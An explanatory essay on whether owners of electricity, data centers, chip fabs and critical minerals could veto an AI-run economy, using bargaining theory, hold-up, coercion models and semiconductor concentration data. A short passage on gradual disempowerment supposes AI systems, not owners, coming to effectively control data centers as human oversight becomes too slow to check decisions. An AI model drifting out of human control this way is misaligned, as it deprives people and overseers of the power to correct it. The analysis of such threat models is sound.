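# Would the Owners of Power Plants, Data Centers and Chip Factories Keep a Veto over an AI-Run Economy?

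## What would it mean to hold a veto over an AI-run economy?

In an AI-run economy, AI systems and machines would do nearly all productive work and most day-to-day management. No country has one yet. Most people would have little work to sell, but some would still own the power plants, data centers (buildings full of computers that run the AI) and fabs (chip factories) that the machines depend on. Perhaps those owners would hold a veto, meaning that they could stop the economy by refusing to supply it. Or perhaps they would only draw a large income from it, like landlords who could not in practice evict their tenants.

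A formal picture of such an economy comes from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that computers can do any job a person can do if they get enough computing power, or "compute", and that the world's stock of compute keeps growing without limit. For each kind of work there is then a rate of exchange between people and machines. If it takes α units of compute to copy one unit of human work, the amount of that work the economy gets done is

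X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do and Q is the compute assigned to the same job. Some work is what Restrepo calls a bottleneck: output cannot keep growing unless this work grows too, or its price rises without limit. Energy production, logistics, policing and the upkeep of infrastructure are likely examples. Crafts and hospitality probably are not, since they could stay the same size while everything else expanded. Machines end up in all the bottleneck work, because an economy that left part of it to a fixed number of people would stall there.

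From then on, output grows in step with compute. People may still earn wages, on average higher than before, but nobody's wage can exceed the value of the compute that would do the same job. Since compute keeps growing while that limit does not rise, labor's share of total income falls toward zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

That result is about income. Restrepo assumes competitive markets, in which each owner receives what their asset adds to output, and takes the growth of compute as given. No owner in the model threatens to withhold anything, so the model leaves open whether the people who collect the income would also have a veto.

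### One task, traced upstream

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls an organization "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and calls the organization that receives it "downstream". A company that asks an AI system to check a year of invoices relies on a long chain of upstream organizations.

The request goes first to a data center, often one owned by a hyperscaler, one of the largest operators, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The calculations run on AI accelerators, specialized chips that are the most expensive item in the building, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). The American firm Nvidia is the leading designer of these chips, but other companies manufacture them. A chip factory, or fab, most likely in Taiwan, prints the processor's circuits on a silicon wafer. For the finest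 patterns, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) also lists more basic supplies, namely ultra-pure wafers, light-sensitive coatings, gases and polishing materials. Three companies make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into a working accelerator.

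The fab and the data center both need electricity from a power plant, which in turn depends on gas wells or on the copper, refined silicon and rare-earth magnets in solar panels and wind turbines. Some minerals also go into the chips themselves, including gallium, a by-product of aluminum refining.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores each of these layers on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in percent. A market with one seller scores 100², or 10,000, and a seller with 90 percent of a market contributes 8,100 by itself. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The figures below are Akimitsu's, as of July 2026.

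| Layer | Leading holder | Share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models, on one routing service | largest provider | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud data centers | three hyperscalers together | 63% | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three makers | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | about 10,000 |
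| Gallium production | China | 99% | 9,804 |

Market concentration rises upstream from AI models to chips, and it is high again in minerals. Electricity has no concentration score because delays, rather than any firm's market share, limit its supply. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years to connect to the grid.

A high HHI score does not by itself give firms power. Two private firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which gives an HHI of at least 1,800 to 3,200, but they have little power over consumers, who can eat something else. Akimitsu responds that each layer in the table is a single production step with few or no ready substitutes. This is plausible for EUV machines but much less so for cloud data centers, where a customer can often move to a competitor.

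### Why institutions have needed people

The owners' position matters because everyone else may lose the leverage they have now. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without people. Labor receives around 60 percent of US national income and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so a firm that wants to grow has to hire people and sell them things they want. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and, in many places, to extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police who will follow orders.

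In Kulveit and colleagues' account, automation would remove the need for people's work and support, without any AI system having to rebel or seize anything. Firms hand work and decisions to AI because their competitors do. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its population, and automated security forces give it less reason to fear public anger. Strikes lose their force when the employer has another way to get the work done. These losses of influence reinforce each other, since companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on lobbying for more of it. The paper describes a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but no longer influence much, and a worse one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

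The closest precedent is the rentier state, a country whose government gets its money from oil or similar exports and so can listen less to its citizens. The precedent is imperfect because oil states still need human soldiers and clerks. No society has ever run without its people's work, so the full argument rests on extrapolation. Critics also doubt that owners and voters would let an economy reach that point.

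Holmes (2026) writes in *The AI curse* that "where there is no need, there is no leverage." This suggests that some people could keep leverage over an AI-run economy. Machines that need no workers still need electricity, chips and land, so the economy would still need whoever controls those. Holmes, a law professor, applies this to the people who live near data centers. The industry cannot manufacture land, water or local permission, and in a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their own area.

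Holmes thinks this leverage lasts only as long as others need permission. A determined government can force the sale of land, override local planning or use emergency powers over the grid. Companies can also get past a refusal. In Saline township, Michigan, a community of 3,000, officials voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. As *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) recounts, the developers sued, the township settled, and the project went ahead.

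Owners of power plants, like small towns, face a difficulty here. A strike works because nobody can separate a worker's effort from the worker, but a power plant can run under a new owner. In Restrepo's economy, machines would even run it. Such an economy depends on the plant, but it depends on the plant's owner only while law or physical control of the site makes the owner's consent a condition of using it.

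### Capital in general, or the bottlenecks?

Some writers on AI nevertheless expect ownership to count for more after automation than it does now. Today an investor can order a factory, but a brilliant engineering team is hard to recognize and hire, and the best people often care about things other than pay. With AI workers, a buyer can run as many copies as they can afford computers for. Money would then turn into results far more directly, while people without money would lose the bargaining power of their labor, so those who were rich at the start would stay on top.

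*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using growth theory. At present, extra machines lose value when there are too few workers to use them, which limits the share of national income that machine owners can take. Once robots can do the work, that limit disappears and the owners' share rises toward 100 percent. Without heavy redistribution, nearly everything ends up with those who began richest and saved the most.

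The objection is that "capital" is too broad a word. If AI makes labor abundant, value moves to whatever still limits production, most likely fabs, electricity and critical minerals. Fabs and power plants are capital, but so are houses, and Trammell and Patel themselves point out that a cheap house in Kansas City plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. So the objection seems right, and it changes the forecast. Power would go to the owners of particular assets, and many people who are rich today could be left without it.

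The owners of a bottleneck would not necessarily take most of the income, because even an essential input can be cheap if enough people sell it. Every economy has depended on natural resources, yet their owners receive only about 5 percent of world income, according to Trammell and Patel.

### Charging more, setting conditions, switching off

Owners can earn income from an asset without having power over the customers who use it. In a hypothetical example, an electric utility supplies a data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts, or 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. Each megawatt-hour costs the utility $50, including a normal return on its plant, and it charges $60. The extra $10 is rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep the asset in use. The utility can collect about $8.8 million a year in rent without having any say in what the data center does.

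Now suppose that the customer's next best choice is to run its own gas turbines at $90 per megawatt-hour. Staying with the utility saves it $30 per megawatt-hour, or $26 million a year, so it would accept substantial demands to keep that saving. The utility could insist that the data center use less power on hot afternoons or turn away certain clients. This is leverage, the ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold something. It is limited, because the customer will buy the turbines if the demands cost it more than it saves by staying.

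With a veto there is no such ceiling. If the customer can get no turbines, no other supplier and no other site for three years, the utility can keep the building dark for three years, whatever the customer offers. Even so, it has stopped only one building. The invoices go to a data center somewhere else. To stop an economy, an owner or a group of owners acting together would have to control so much of the supply that the remainder could not carry the essential load. (Trammell and Patel note that power can also come from the capacity to destroy, which people might keep after nobody needs their work. A veto in the present sense is narrower and rests on holding something that production requires.)

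The supplier of a mineral can hold a veto while collecting little rent. Akimitsu uses a standard result from cost theory, that a 1 percent rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the product by θ percent, where θ is the input's share of that cost. Gallium's share of a chip's cost is negligible. If it were a tenth of 1 percent, a tenfold rise in the gallium price would add only about 0.9 percent to the cost of the chip. But losing the gallium would stop production of any chip that requires it once stocks ran out. Akimitsu concludes that the danger at such chokepoints is almost entirely lost supply, not higher prices. This holds at today's prices, but a sole seller could in principle use the power to refuse supply to collect rent, raising the price until gallium's share of the cost was no longer small.

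The gallium trade also shows that the legal owner of an asset may not be its effective controller, who decides whether it runs or whom it supplies. Refiners in China produce the metal, but the Chinese government decided to restrict exports, regardless of who owned the refineries. It began requiring export licenses in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply.

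An owner who approves whatever an AI manager proposes, and could not run the plant without it, may keep receiving the income for years after losing the ability to refuse. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and *All Watched Over* (2026) asks whether that country would be ruled by the company that owns the data center or by the AI. Kulveit and colleagues give some reasons to think it could be the AI. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose to firms that delegate to AI, and the decisions may become too fast and too many for people to check.

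### What a veto requires

The owner of an input therefore holds a veto over an AI-run economy only if the input is necessary, it can't be replaced soon, the owner really controls it, and others believe the owner would withhold it. Chips, data centers and electricity could each meet some of these four conditions and fail others, so each needs its own test.

An AI-run economy would clearly need electricity, but it is less clear that it would need any particular kind of facility. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* raises the possibility that demand for big data centers will decline as developers make strong models smaller and cheaper to run. *All Watched Over* describes the opposite trend, toward larger systems in ever larger data centers, because more intelligence has so far taken more compute, data and power. Both may be right about different kinds of work. Whether the owners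 of large data centers would hold a veto depends on whether the economy's essential work could move to small machines owned by many people.

A veto depends on how long an asset would take to replace, as well as on whether it can be replaced. A leading fab costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on know-how that rivals find hard to copy. Refining looks easier to rebuild. Akimitsu finds that refining is concentrated because of where countries built their plants, not where the ore lies. Gallium is found in trace amounts in aluminum ores, and silicon comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals in the earth's crust. Other countries could build refineries, so a veto over these materials would last about as long as it took to build them. AI systems able to design and build plants might shorten that time.

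Control is what Saline township turned out to lack, although it had held a vote and had the formal right to refuse.

Whether others believe an owner's threat to cut off supply depends on how much the owner would lose by carrying it out. A utility that disconnects its largest customer loses the revenue and probably ends up in court. China's ban on gallium and germanium exports shows that a state will sometimes carry out such a threat, but the ban was aimed at one foreign buyer. It is weak evidence that owners would shut down the economy that supplies their own food and medicine.

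## Where does a bottleneck owner's bargaining power come from?

An owner who cuts off a customer loses a sale, and the customer loses whatever it would have made with the supply. Economists use bargaining theory to compare those two losses. They start from each party's outside option, which is what it would get without a deal, and work out how the two would divide the extra value a deal creates.

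Nash gave the standard answer in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considered cases such as a single seller facing a single buyer, or an employer facing a union, and assumed that both sides are rational, know what the other wants and bargain equally well. He then set three requirements. The parties should not choose a deal if another would be better for both, parties in identical positions should gain equally, and removing options they would not have chosen anyway should not change the deal. The only rule that meets all three is to pick the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. If both measure their gains in money, they gain the same amount.

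Suppose that the operator of an AI system and the owner of a power plant can create 100 by working together. Without a deal, the operator could make 20 using its next-best supplier, and the owner could make 5 by selling elsewhere. Apart they would have 25, so the deal adds 75, and each gets half of that on top of their outside option. The owner receives 5 + 37.5 = 42.5 and the operator 57.5. (If the owner's payment is x, the product of the gains is (x − 5)(80 − x), which is highest at 42.5.)

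Now suppose new generators raise the operator's outside option to 90. The deal then adds only 5, and the owner gets 7.5. The plant produces as much electricity as before, but its owner's payment has fallen by more than 80 percent.

The owner can ask for things other than money. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) defines power as the ability to make someone do what they would otherwise not want to do, and treats a higher price as just one case of it. In the example above, the operator is 80 better off with the owner's electricity than without it, so the owner could extract at most 80, whether as 80 in cash or as 30 in cash plus conditions that cost the operator 50. An owner who wants a say in what the AI does has to give up some income for it. With the new generators in place, the cash and the conditions together can cost the operator at most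 10.

This bargaining power does not give the owner a veto. If the owner refuses, the operator falls from 100 to 20 but carries on. Refusal stops the activity only when the operator has no outside option, and even then Nash's model predicts a deal, because both sides gain from one. The owner has a veto that holds against every offer only if it prefers the stoppage to any payment.

### Who can wait longer?

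*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reviews models of the haggling itself, which Nash did not describe. In these models, the two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay leaves both worse off. If both are equally patient and the rounds are short, they split the 100 equally. The operator's outside option of 20 makes no difference, because the owner knows the operator wouldn't give up 50 to take 20. If the outside option were 90, the owner would have to match it and would keep 10.

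| | Owner's share, Nash split | Owner's share, alternating offers |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's alternative is worth 20 | 42.5 | 50 |
| Operator's alternative is worth 90 | 7.5 | 10 |

*An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) compared the two predictions in the laboratory and found that the alternating-offers model did well against the conventional one. If that result carries over to infrastructure, a substitute weakens an owner's bargaining position only if it is good enough that the operator would switch to it.

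Bargaining power also depends on patience. In the simplest version of the model, each side's share is proportional to the rate at which the *other* side loses value through delay. If the operator loses 20 percent a year by waiting and the owner loses 5 percent, the owner gets 20/(20 + 5), or 80 percent. If delay instead costs each side a fixed sum per day, the side with the lower daily cost takes all or nearly all of the gain. An operator with billions of dollars' worth of idle chips is in a hurry. A mine owner can leave the ore in the ground, but a power plant owner with loans to repay may be in a hurry too. Binmore and colleagues also discount any claim that an offer is final, unless the side making it would have an interest in carrying out the threat.

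*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) reconciles the two approaches by showing that alternating offers lead to Nash's split if the "no deal" payoffs are chosen correctly. These payoffs are the parties' outside options if they mainly fear that talks will collapse for good, and what each receives during the dispute if they mainly fear delay. The difference could be large for a data center. Replacement generators may be worth 90 once they are running, but if they take two years to arrive, the operator makes little or nothing in the meantime.

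### Investments that cannot move

Outside options also change when one side builds something for the other. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a printing press whose owner leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. That just covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 to run it. Once the press is in place, the owner cannot recover the full $4,000 elsewhere. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day, and moving the press would bring in the equivalent of only $1,000 a day after running costs. The first publisher can therefore push the rate down to almost $3,500 and still get its pages printed, which takes away almost $2,000 a day that the owner was counting on to pay for the press. With no second publisher nearby, $3,000 a day would be at risk.

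Economists call it hold-up when one side exploits an investment that the other cannot move. Klein and colleagues credit the phrase to Victor Goldberg and much of the idea to Oliver Williamson, who wrote in the 1970s about "ex post small numbers opportunism". Before signing a contract, a buyer may have dozens of possible suppliers. Afterward, the buyer and the chosen supplier are stuck with each other, and either may be tempted to renegotiate the terms.

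The press owner can also pressure the publisher for more money, because a newspaper cannot postpone tomorrow's edition. The owner might invent a breakdown or high repair bills to justify the demand. A lawsuit offers the publisher limited protection because it causes the delay the publisher fears. Klein and colleagues point to Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium in the 1970s and was still in litigation nearly three years later.

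A gas plant built for one data center, with no connection to the public grid, is much like the printing press, because the data center cannot quickly find other power and the plant cannot easily find another customer. This kind of hold-up can happen without a monopoly. Even if a hundred firms had competed to build the plant, and a measure of market concentration such as the HHI looked normal, the winner could still threaten to cut off the data center's power. That threat lasts about as long as it takes to install a replacement power source.

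Customers who expect a bottleneck owner to use its bargaining power protect themselves by signing long contracts, keeping larger stocks, paying for standby equipment they would not otherwise need, or buying the asset outright. Klein and colleagues expect common ownership to become more likely as assets become more specialized. They observe that newspapers usually own their presses, while book publishers, who can tolerate delays, usually hire them. Of these responses, buying the asset matters most to the owners of power plants and data centers. If AI companies own the plants they depend on, no outside owner can withhold the power, and whoever controls the AI companies has the leverage.

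### How much of the supply must an owner control?

Hold-up gives an owner power over one customer, but power over an economy requires a large share of the supply. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) calculate how large that share must be for a dominant state that threatens to cut foreign firms off from its inputs.

They treat an input as a basket of similar products from different suppliers. The controlled share, w, is the fraction of the buyer's spending on the basket that goes to supplies the state can withhold. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily the buyer can switch between suppliers. With s = 2, a supplier whose price rises by 1 percent relative to its rivals' sells about 2 percent less relative to them. If the state withdraws everything it controls, the basket's price index, meaning the cost of getting one useful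 unit of the input, goes up by a factor of

(1/(1 − w))^(1/(s − 1))

The cost rises even if none of the remaining suppliers charges more, because the buyer is left with a narrower range of products that fit its needs less well. To derive the formula, note that the index is a sum with one term per supplier, and the whole sum is raised to the power 1/(1 − s). Each term's fraction of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending, so removing the share w leaves 1 − w of the sum. Raising this to the same power gives the factor above.

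| Controlled share withdrawn | s = 1.78 | s = 2 | s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 85% | 11 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 47 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 367 | 100 | 2.5 |

Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 6 for goods and most services, and 1.78 for finance, where alternatives are harder to find. At an elasticity of 6, near-total control multiplies the cost by only 2.5. At 2, the last few percentage points of control matter much more. A state that slips from 95 to 85 percent control still dominates the market, but it can threaten to multiply the cost by only 6.7, down from 20.

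Russia is the main example in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026). It built up its own payment system after 2014 and connected to Chinese ones. Western countries still provided most of the world's financial services in 2022, but their financial sanctions on Russia had a somewhat muted effect. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger think that an alternative supplier with a 10 percent share is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure.

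This is discouraging for private owners who hope to act together. Suppose that twenty companies each own 5 percent of a country's data centers and s is 2. One company that withdraws raises its customers' costs by about 5 percent. Nineteen withdrawing together could raise costs twentyfold, but if two of the nineteen stay open, two-thirds of that effect is gone. Those two would also gain many new customers, so each company has a good reason to stay open while the others withdraw.

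The theory also suggests that an owner can lose leverage by using it too freely. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant state may do better by selling cheaply, which discourages other countries from building their own supply, and by binding itself to rules that limit its demands. High prices and frequent threats encourage those countries to build. Similarly, a power company that charges all it can today gives its customers a reason to pay for generators that will replace it, so to some extent it gives up later leverage for higher profits now.

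### From states to power plants

The formula can mislead when the owner is a company and the customer is an entire economy. Clayton and colleagues assume that the target is small enough for the remaining suppliers to serve it without raising their prices. That is reasonable for one country buying on a world market, but it can be badly wrong for a whole industry. Gallium from one refinery is much like gallium from another, so the elasticity between refineries should be very high. If it were 50, the formula would imply that losing 99 percent of the supply raises the cost by only about 10 percent. A single small buyer might get all it needs from the remaining 1 percent, but the world's chipmakers could not. In an AI-run economy, an owner's bargaining power would depend on how much the remaining suppliers can produce, and a low elasticity is only one reason an owner could be hard to replace.

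Time matters in the same way. The calculation describes the medium run, after buyers have rearranged their purchases, and leaves the time needed to build new capacity for later research. An owner's power on the first day of a stoppage could be much greater. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) models this short run. In the model, prices stay fixed, customers who lose a supplier turn to their other existing suppliers, and shortages spread because factories need their inputs in nearly fixed proportions. The paper uses data on 80 economies and 50 industries to simulate a complete break in trade between every pair of countries, 3,160 breaks in all.

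By one measure, a country has power over another only if a break between them would hurt the other more, with each loss taken as a share of that country's economy. In the median pair, one side's loss is more than four times the other's. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1 percent or less. Most of this imbalance comes from size, since the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy. A single power company facing an AI-run economy would be the smaller side, so it could do serious damage and still suffer proportionally more.

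A power company is also subject to the laws of the country it supplies, whose government can order it to keep running, whereas in the model the dominant state and the foreign firms it threatens have no authority over each other. A state can combine threats by withholding loans, chips and payment services at the same time, while most companies have only one thing to withhold. Clayton and colleagues also count a country's domestic production separately from the imports that a foreign state can cut off, because domestic production reduces the harm from a cutoff. The equivalent here is whatever the AI operator makes for itself, so an owner who controls 95 percent of the electricity on the market might have little leverage over an operator with its own generators.

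### Cheap inputs that can stop production

An owner might control nearly all of something that costs the customer very little. Akimitsu uses gallium to show that such an owner threatens customers with lost supply, not higher prices.

Akimitsu's rule, that a price rise passes through in proportion to the input's share of the cost, is exact only for small changes. The effect of a large rise depends on whether the customer can use less of the input. Suppose an input accounts for 1 percent of costs and its price rises to 20 times its old level. Clayton and colleagues' main estimates assume that buyers keep the shares of their spending on finance and on everything else constant. If that held for this input too, buyers would use much less of it, and total costs would be multiplied by 20^0.01, a rise of about 3 percent. If a customer needs a fixed amount of the input, costs rise by 19 percent. Many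 customers would pay even that, but a customer that needs a fixed amount would have no product to sell if it lost the input altogether.

Akimitsu's evidence on minerals suggests that real customers are somewhere in between. They learn to use less of a material but seldom do without it. The US Department of Energy estimates that doubling the price would cut the heavy rare-earth content of certain magnets by about 43 percent. Engineers long expected manufacturers to switch from copper to aluminum once copper cost three times as much as aluminum. Copper has cost more than three and a half times as much for most of the past five years, and manufacturers have not switched.

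Electricity partly fits the pattern. It is the largest cost of running an AI model once the hardware is in place, so a higher price quickly raises operating costs. But Akimitsu notes that it is a small part of the full cost, including chips and buildings. In a hypothetical data center where electricity makes up 10 percent of the full cost, doubling its price raises the full cost by 10 percent, while cutting it off idles the equipment that accounts for most of the other 90 percent. The operator would pay several times the normal price to avoid a cutoff, at least until it could arrange another supply.

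Sellers of such inputs don't already charge several times the normal price, usually because they compete with one another. A government that controlled all of these sellers through export licenses could exploit buyers' dependence on the inputs, which competition had kept from raising the price.

### When every layer has its own owner

An AI-run economy would need chips, data centers and electricity all at once. If a different owner fully controlled each one, any owner could block production, but that power would not let any of them claim the full value of what is produced.

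The economics of this goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838. In a simple example with no costs, an AI service has 100 − P customers at price P and needs one unit of chip capacity and one unit of power for each customer. A single owner of both inputs would charge 50, serve 50 customers and earn 2,500. Two separate owners, each choosing a price while taking the other's as given, would both charge 33.3. The service would then cost 66.7, 33.3 customers would buy it, and the owners would earn about 1,111 each. Together they would earn less than the single owner, and customers would pay more, because each owner ignores the sales that a higher price takes away from the other.

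| Separate owners of essential inputs | Price of the service | Customers served | Income per owner | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 2,222 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 9 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 900 |

Something similar happens when one monopolist sells to another, which adds its own markup before selling to the public. Akimitsu cites Joseph Spengler's 1950 analysis of this problem, known as double marginalization. In the example above, the first monopolist would charge 50 and the second 75. Only 25 customers would buy, and the two firms would earn a combined 1,875.

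Owners who negotiate instead of posting prices could avoid the waste, but they would still have to share. If four owners and an AI operator are all indispensable and none has an outside option, extending Nash's equal split to five parties gives each 20 out of 100. An owner who insists on 60 leaves the other four parties with 10 apiece. If an owner refuses any deal, the others lose a combined 80, so together they would be willing to spend up to that much to replace what the owner supplies.

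An owner's power to stop production therefore depends on whether customers can get the same input from someone else. If there are twenty data center companies, almost all of them have to act together to stop anything, because customers can move from one to another. The sole maker of an essential machine needs no allies among the power companies, because stopping one layer stops them all. But that maker still couldn't run an AI-based economy on its own terms without the consent of every other indispensable owner, and each of those would want its own terms.

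These owners also have little reason to act together. A chipmaker sells more when electricity is cheap, and a power company sells more when chips are cheap. Each gains from more competition in the other's market, so the owner of one bottleneck may be willing to finance the removal of another.

### Most of the income, none of the say

In Restrepo's fully automated economy, the owners of computing power end up with nearly all the income. They could do so without having any leverage at all. In the long run, output in that economy is close to

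Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the amount of compute that would be needed to copy the work people do, and A is the output from one unit. (Restrepo adds a further term for work that people keep to themselves, which stops mattering as Q grows.) The price of a unit of compute is also A.

In an economy with 990 units of compute, human work equivalent to another 10, and A = 1, compute earns 99 percent of all income. An owner with 400 units receives 400, or 40 percent of output. If this owner switches the machines off, output falls from 1,000 to 600, but the lost 400 is the owner's own income. Everyone else still earns 600 because the remaining machines are as productive as before, so threatening a shutdown gives the owner no leverage over them.

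The example is stark because units of compute are interchangeable in Restrepo's model and output rises linearly with the total. Real customers have contracts with particular data centers and would need time to move, which makes hold-up possible again. Restrepo also treats energy and computing power as a single resource for physical work, so the model leaves out bargaining between the owner of a power plant and the owner of the data center it supplies. An owner who controls one necessary part of that combined resource could have far more leverage than an owner of 40 percent of the whole.

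Restrepo suggests that governments could spread the income more widely by redistributing it as a universal income, or by treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its returns. Redistribution would give the owner of the 400 units something to withhold after all. If a 50% tax on compute paid for everyone's basic income, switching off those machines would take 200 out of the public budget, and a government might concede a lot to prevent that.

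## How strong is the position of those who make the chips?

Restrepo treats units of compute as interchangeable, but several steps in manufacturing them depend on only one or two suppliers. Akimitsu gives the following HHI scores as of July 2026, mostly from 2025 market data. The last column is 10,000 divided by the HHI, which is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. For wafers, fab equipment and accelerators, Akimitsu reports only a leading share, so the table shows the lowest HHI that share allows.

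| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Silicon wafers | 90% (five firms) | at least 1,620 | at most 6.2 |
| Fab equipment of all kinds | 70% (five firms) | at least 980 | at most 10.2 |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
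| Finished AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,396 | at most 1.4 |
| *For comparison:* cloud data centers | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| *For comparison:* use of leading AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

### From design software to finished accelerator

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia lay out an accelerator's billions of transistors with specialized design software, and three firms sell about three-quarters of that software. A new competitor would need good programs that also follow each fab's own manufacturing rules exactly. If the software firms cut off their customers, work on future chips would stop, but fabs could keep making chips whose designs were already finished.

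Wafers are different because a fab uses them up every day, so one that lost its supply would have to stop once its stocks ran out. But five firms share 90 percent of the market, so the average one controls only 18 percent and would need allies to stop the industry.

The next step depends on ASML alone, because fabs need its EUV machines to make chips of the 5-nanometer generation and anything more advanced, including AI accelerators, according to the OECD. Inside each machine, a laser vaporizes tens of thousands of tin droplets a second to produce the light, and ASML and its suppliers spent about two decades getting this to work in mass production. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025 and earned a gross margin of 52.8 percent on its total sales, according to Parallel's *Semiconductors Market Research Report*, a machine-written summary that takes the figures from ASML's annual report.

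ASML has few customers, however. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) reports ten of ASML's newest machines in use across four chipmakers.

The fab then turns wafers into processors. Foundries are companies that make chips for other firms to sell. The largest, TSMC, took a record 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and the Chinese foundry SMIC 5.4 percent (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). Those three shares give an HHI of about 5,300. They cover both old and new types of chip, and the result depends on how the market is defined. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, defines chip manufacturing more broadly and expects TSMC's share to be only 44 percent in 2026.

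TSMC has rivals at the leading edge. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Yet Samsung's share of foundry revenue fell in the following quarter. To switch foundries, engineers have to adapt a chip's design to the new fab's rules and then test it on the new production line. This takes long enough to leave the chip designer exposed to the kind of hold-up that Klein and colleagues described.

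The three makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, also depend on the foundries, since each stack of memory sits on a base chip. 蘇 reports that Samsung's foundry has been winning orders for base chips made with advanced processes.

Advanced packaging comes last, and TSMC does most of it, so a designer that moved its processors to Samsung or Intel might still need TSMC to assemble them. TSMC is adding capacity quickly, and Zeng puts its target for CoWoS, its main packaging technology for AI chips, at 125,000 wafers a month. In *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, Qin and Yang (2026) describe how TSMC is turning sugarcane fields in Taibao, a city of about 40,000 people, into one of the world's largest packaging sites.

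### Firms, countries and an old number

The chip scores in the table are calculated by firm, whereas Akimitsu's mineral scores, such as 9,804 for gallium, are calculated by country. A country may contain many producers that compete unless their government makes them act together, and no single gallium refiner has a position like ASML's.

A score can change a great deal depending on whether it counts organizations or countries. Akimitsu's HHI for the organizations that develop leading AI models was around 490 in 2025, but counting by country raises it above 5,000, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. The score of 4,174 for memory implies that the two smaller makers each have a little over a fifth of the market. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so counting by home country would raise the score to about 6,600, higher than Akimitsu's figure for cobalt refining.

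Akimitsu also puts 92 percent of leading-edge logic fabrication in Taiwan, but the figure comes from a 2021 source. Parallel traces the same number to a report by the US Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group, which covered chips below 10 nm and assigned the other 8 percent to South Korea. The report gave the United States no share, but TSMC has now been making 4 nm chips there in high volume for two years, so Taiwan's share in late 2026 is almost certainly lower. According to SemiMedia, the research firm TrendForce expects the United States to have about 28 percent of advanced capacity by 2030, which would leave at most about 72 percent for Taiwan.

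But TSMC owns much of the new American capacity. Its American fabs make the world less dependent on Taiwan and give the US government authority over more of the fabs, but they do little to reduce anyone's dependence on TSMC.

### How long does a new fab take?

TSMC's fabs in Phoenix, Arizona, offer the best recent evidence. TSMC says it picked the site in 2020, when it planned to spend $12 billion there. The first fab reached volume production in late 2024. Its yields (the proportion of chips that work) are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. So the world's most experienced foundry took about four years to go from choosing a site to producing in volume.

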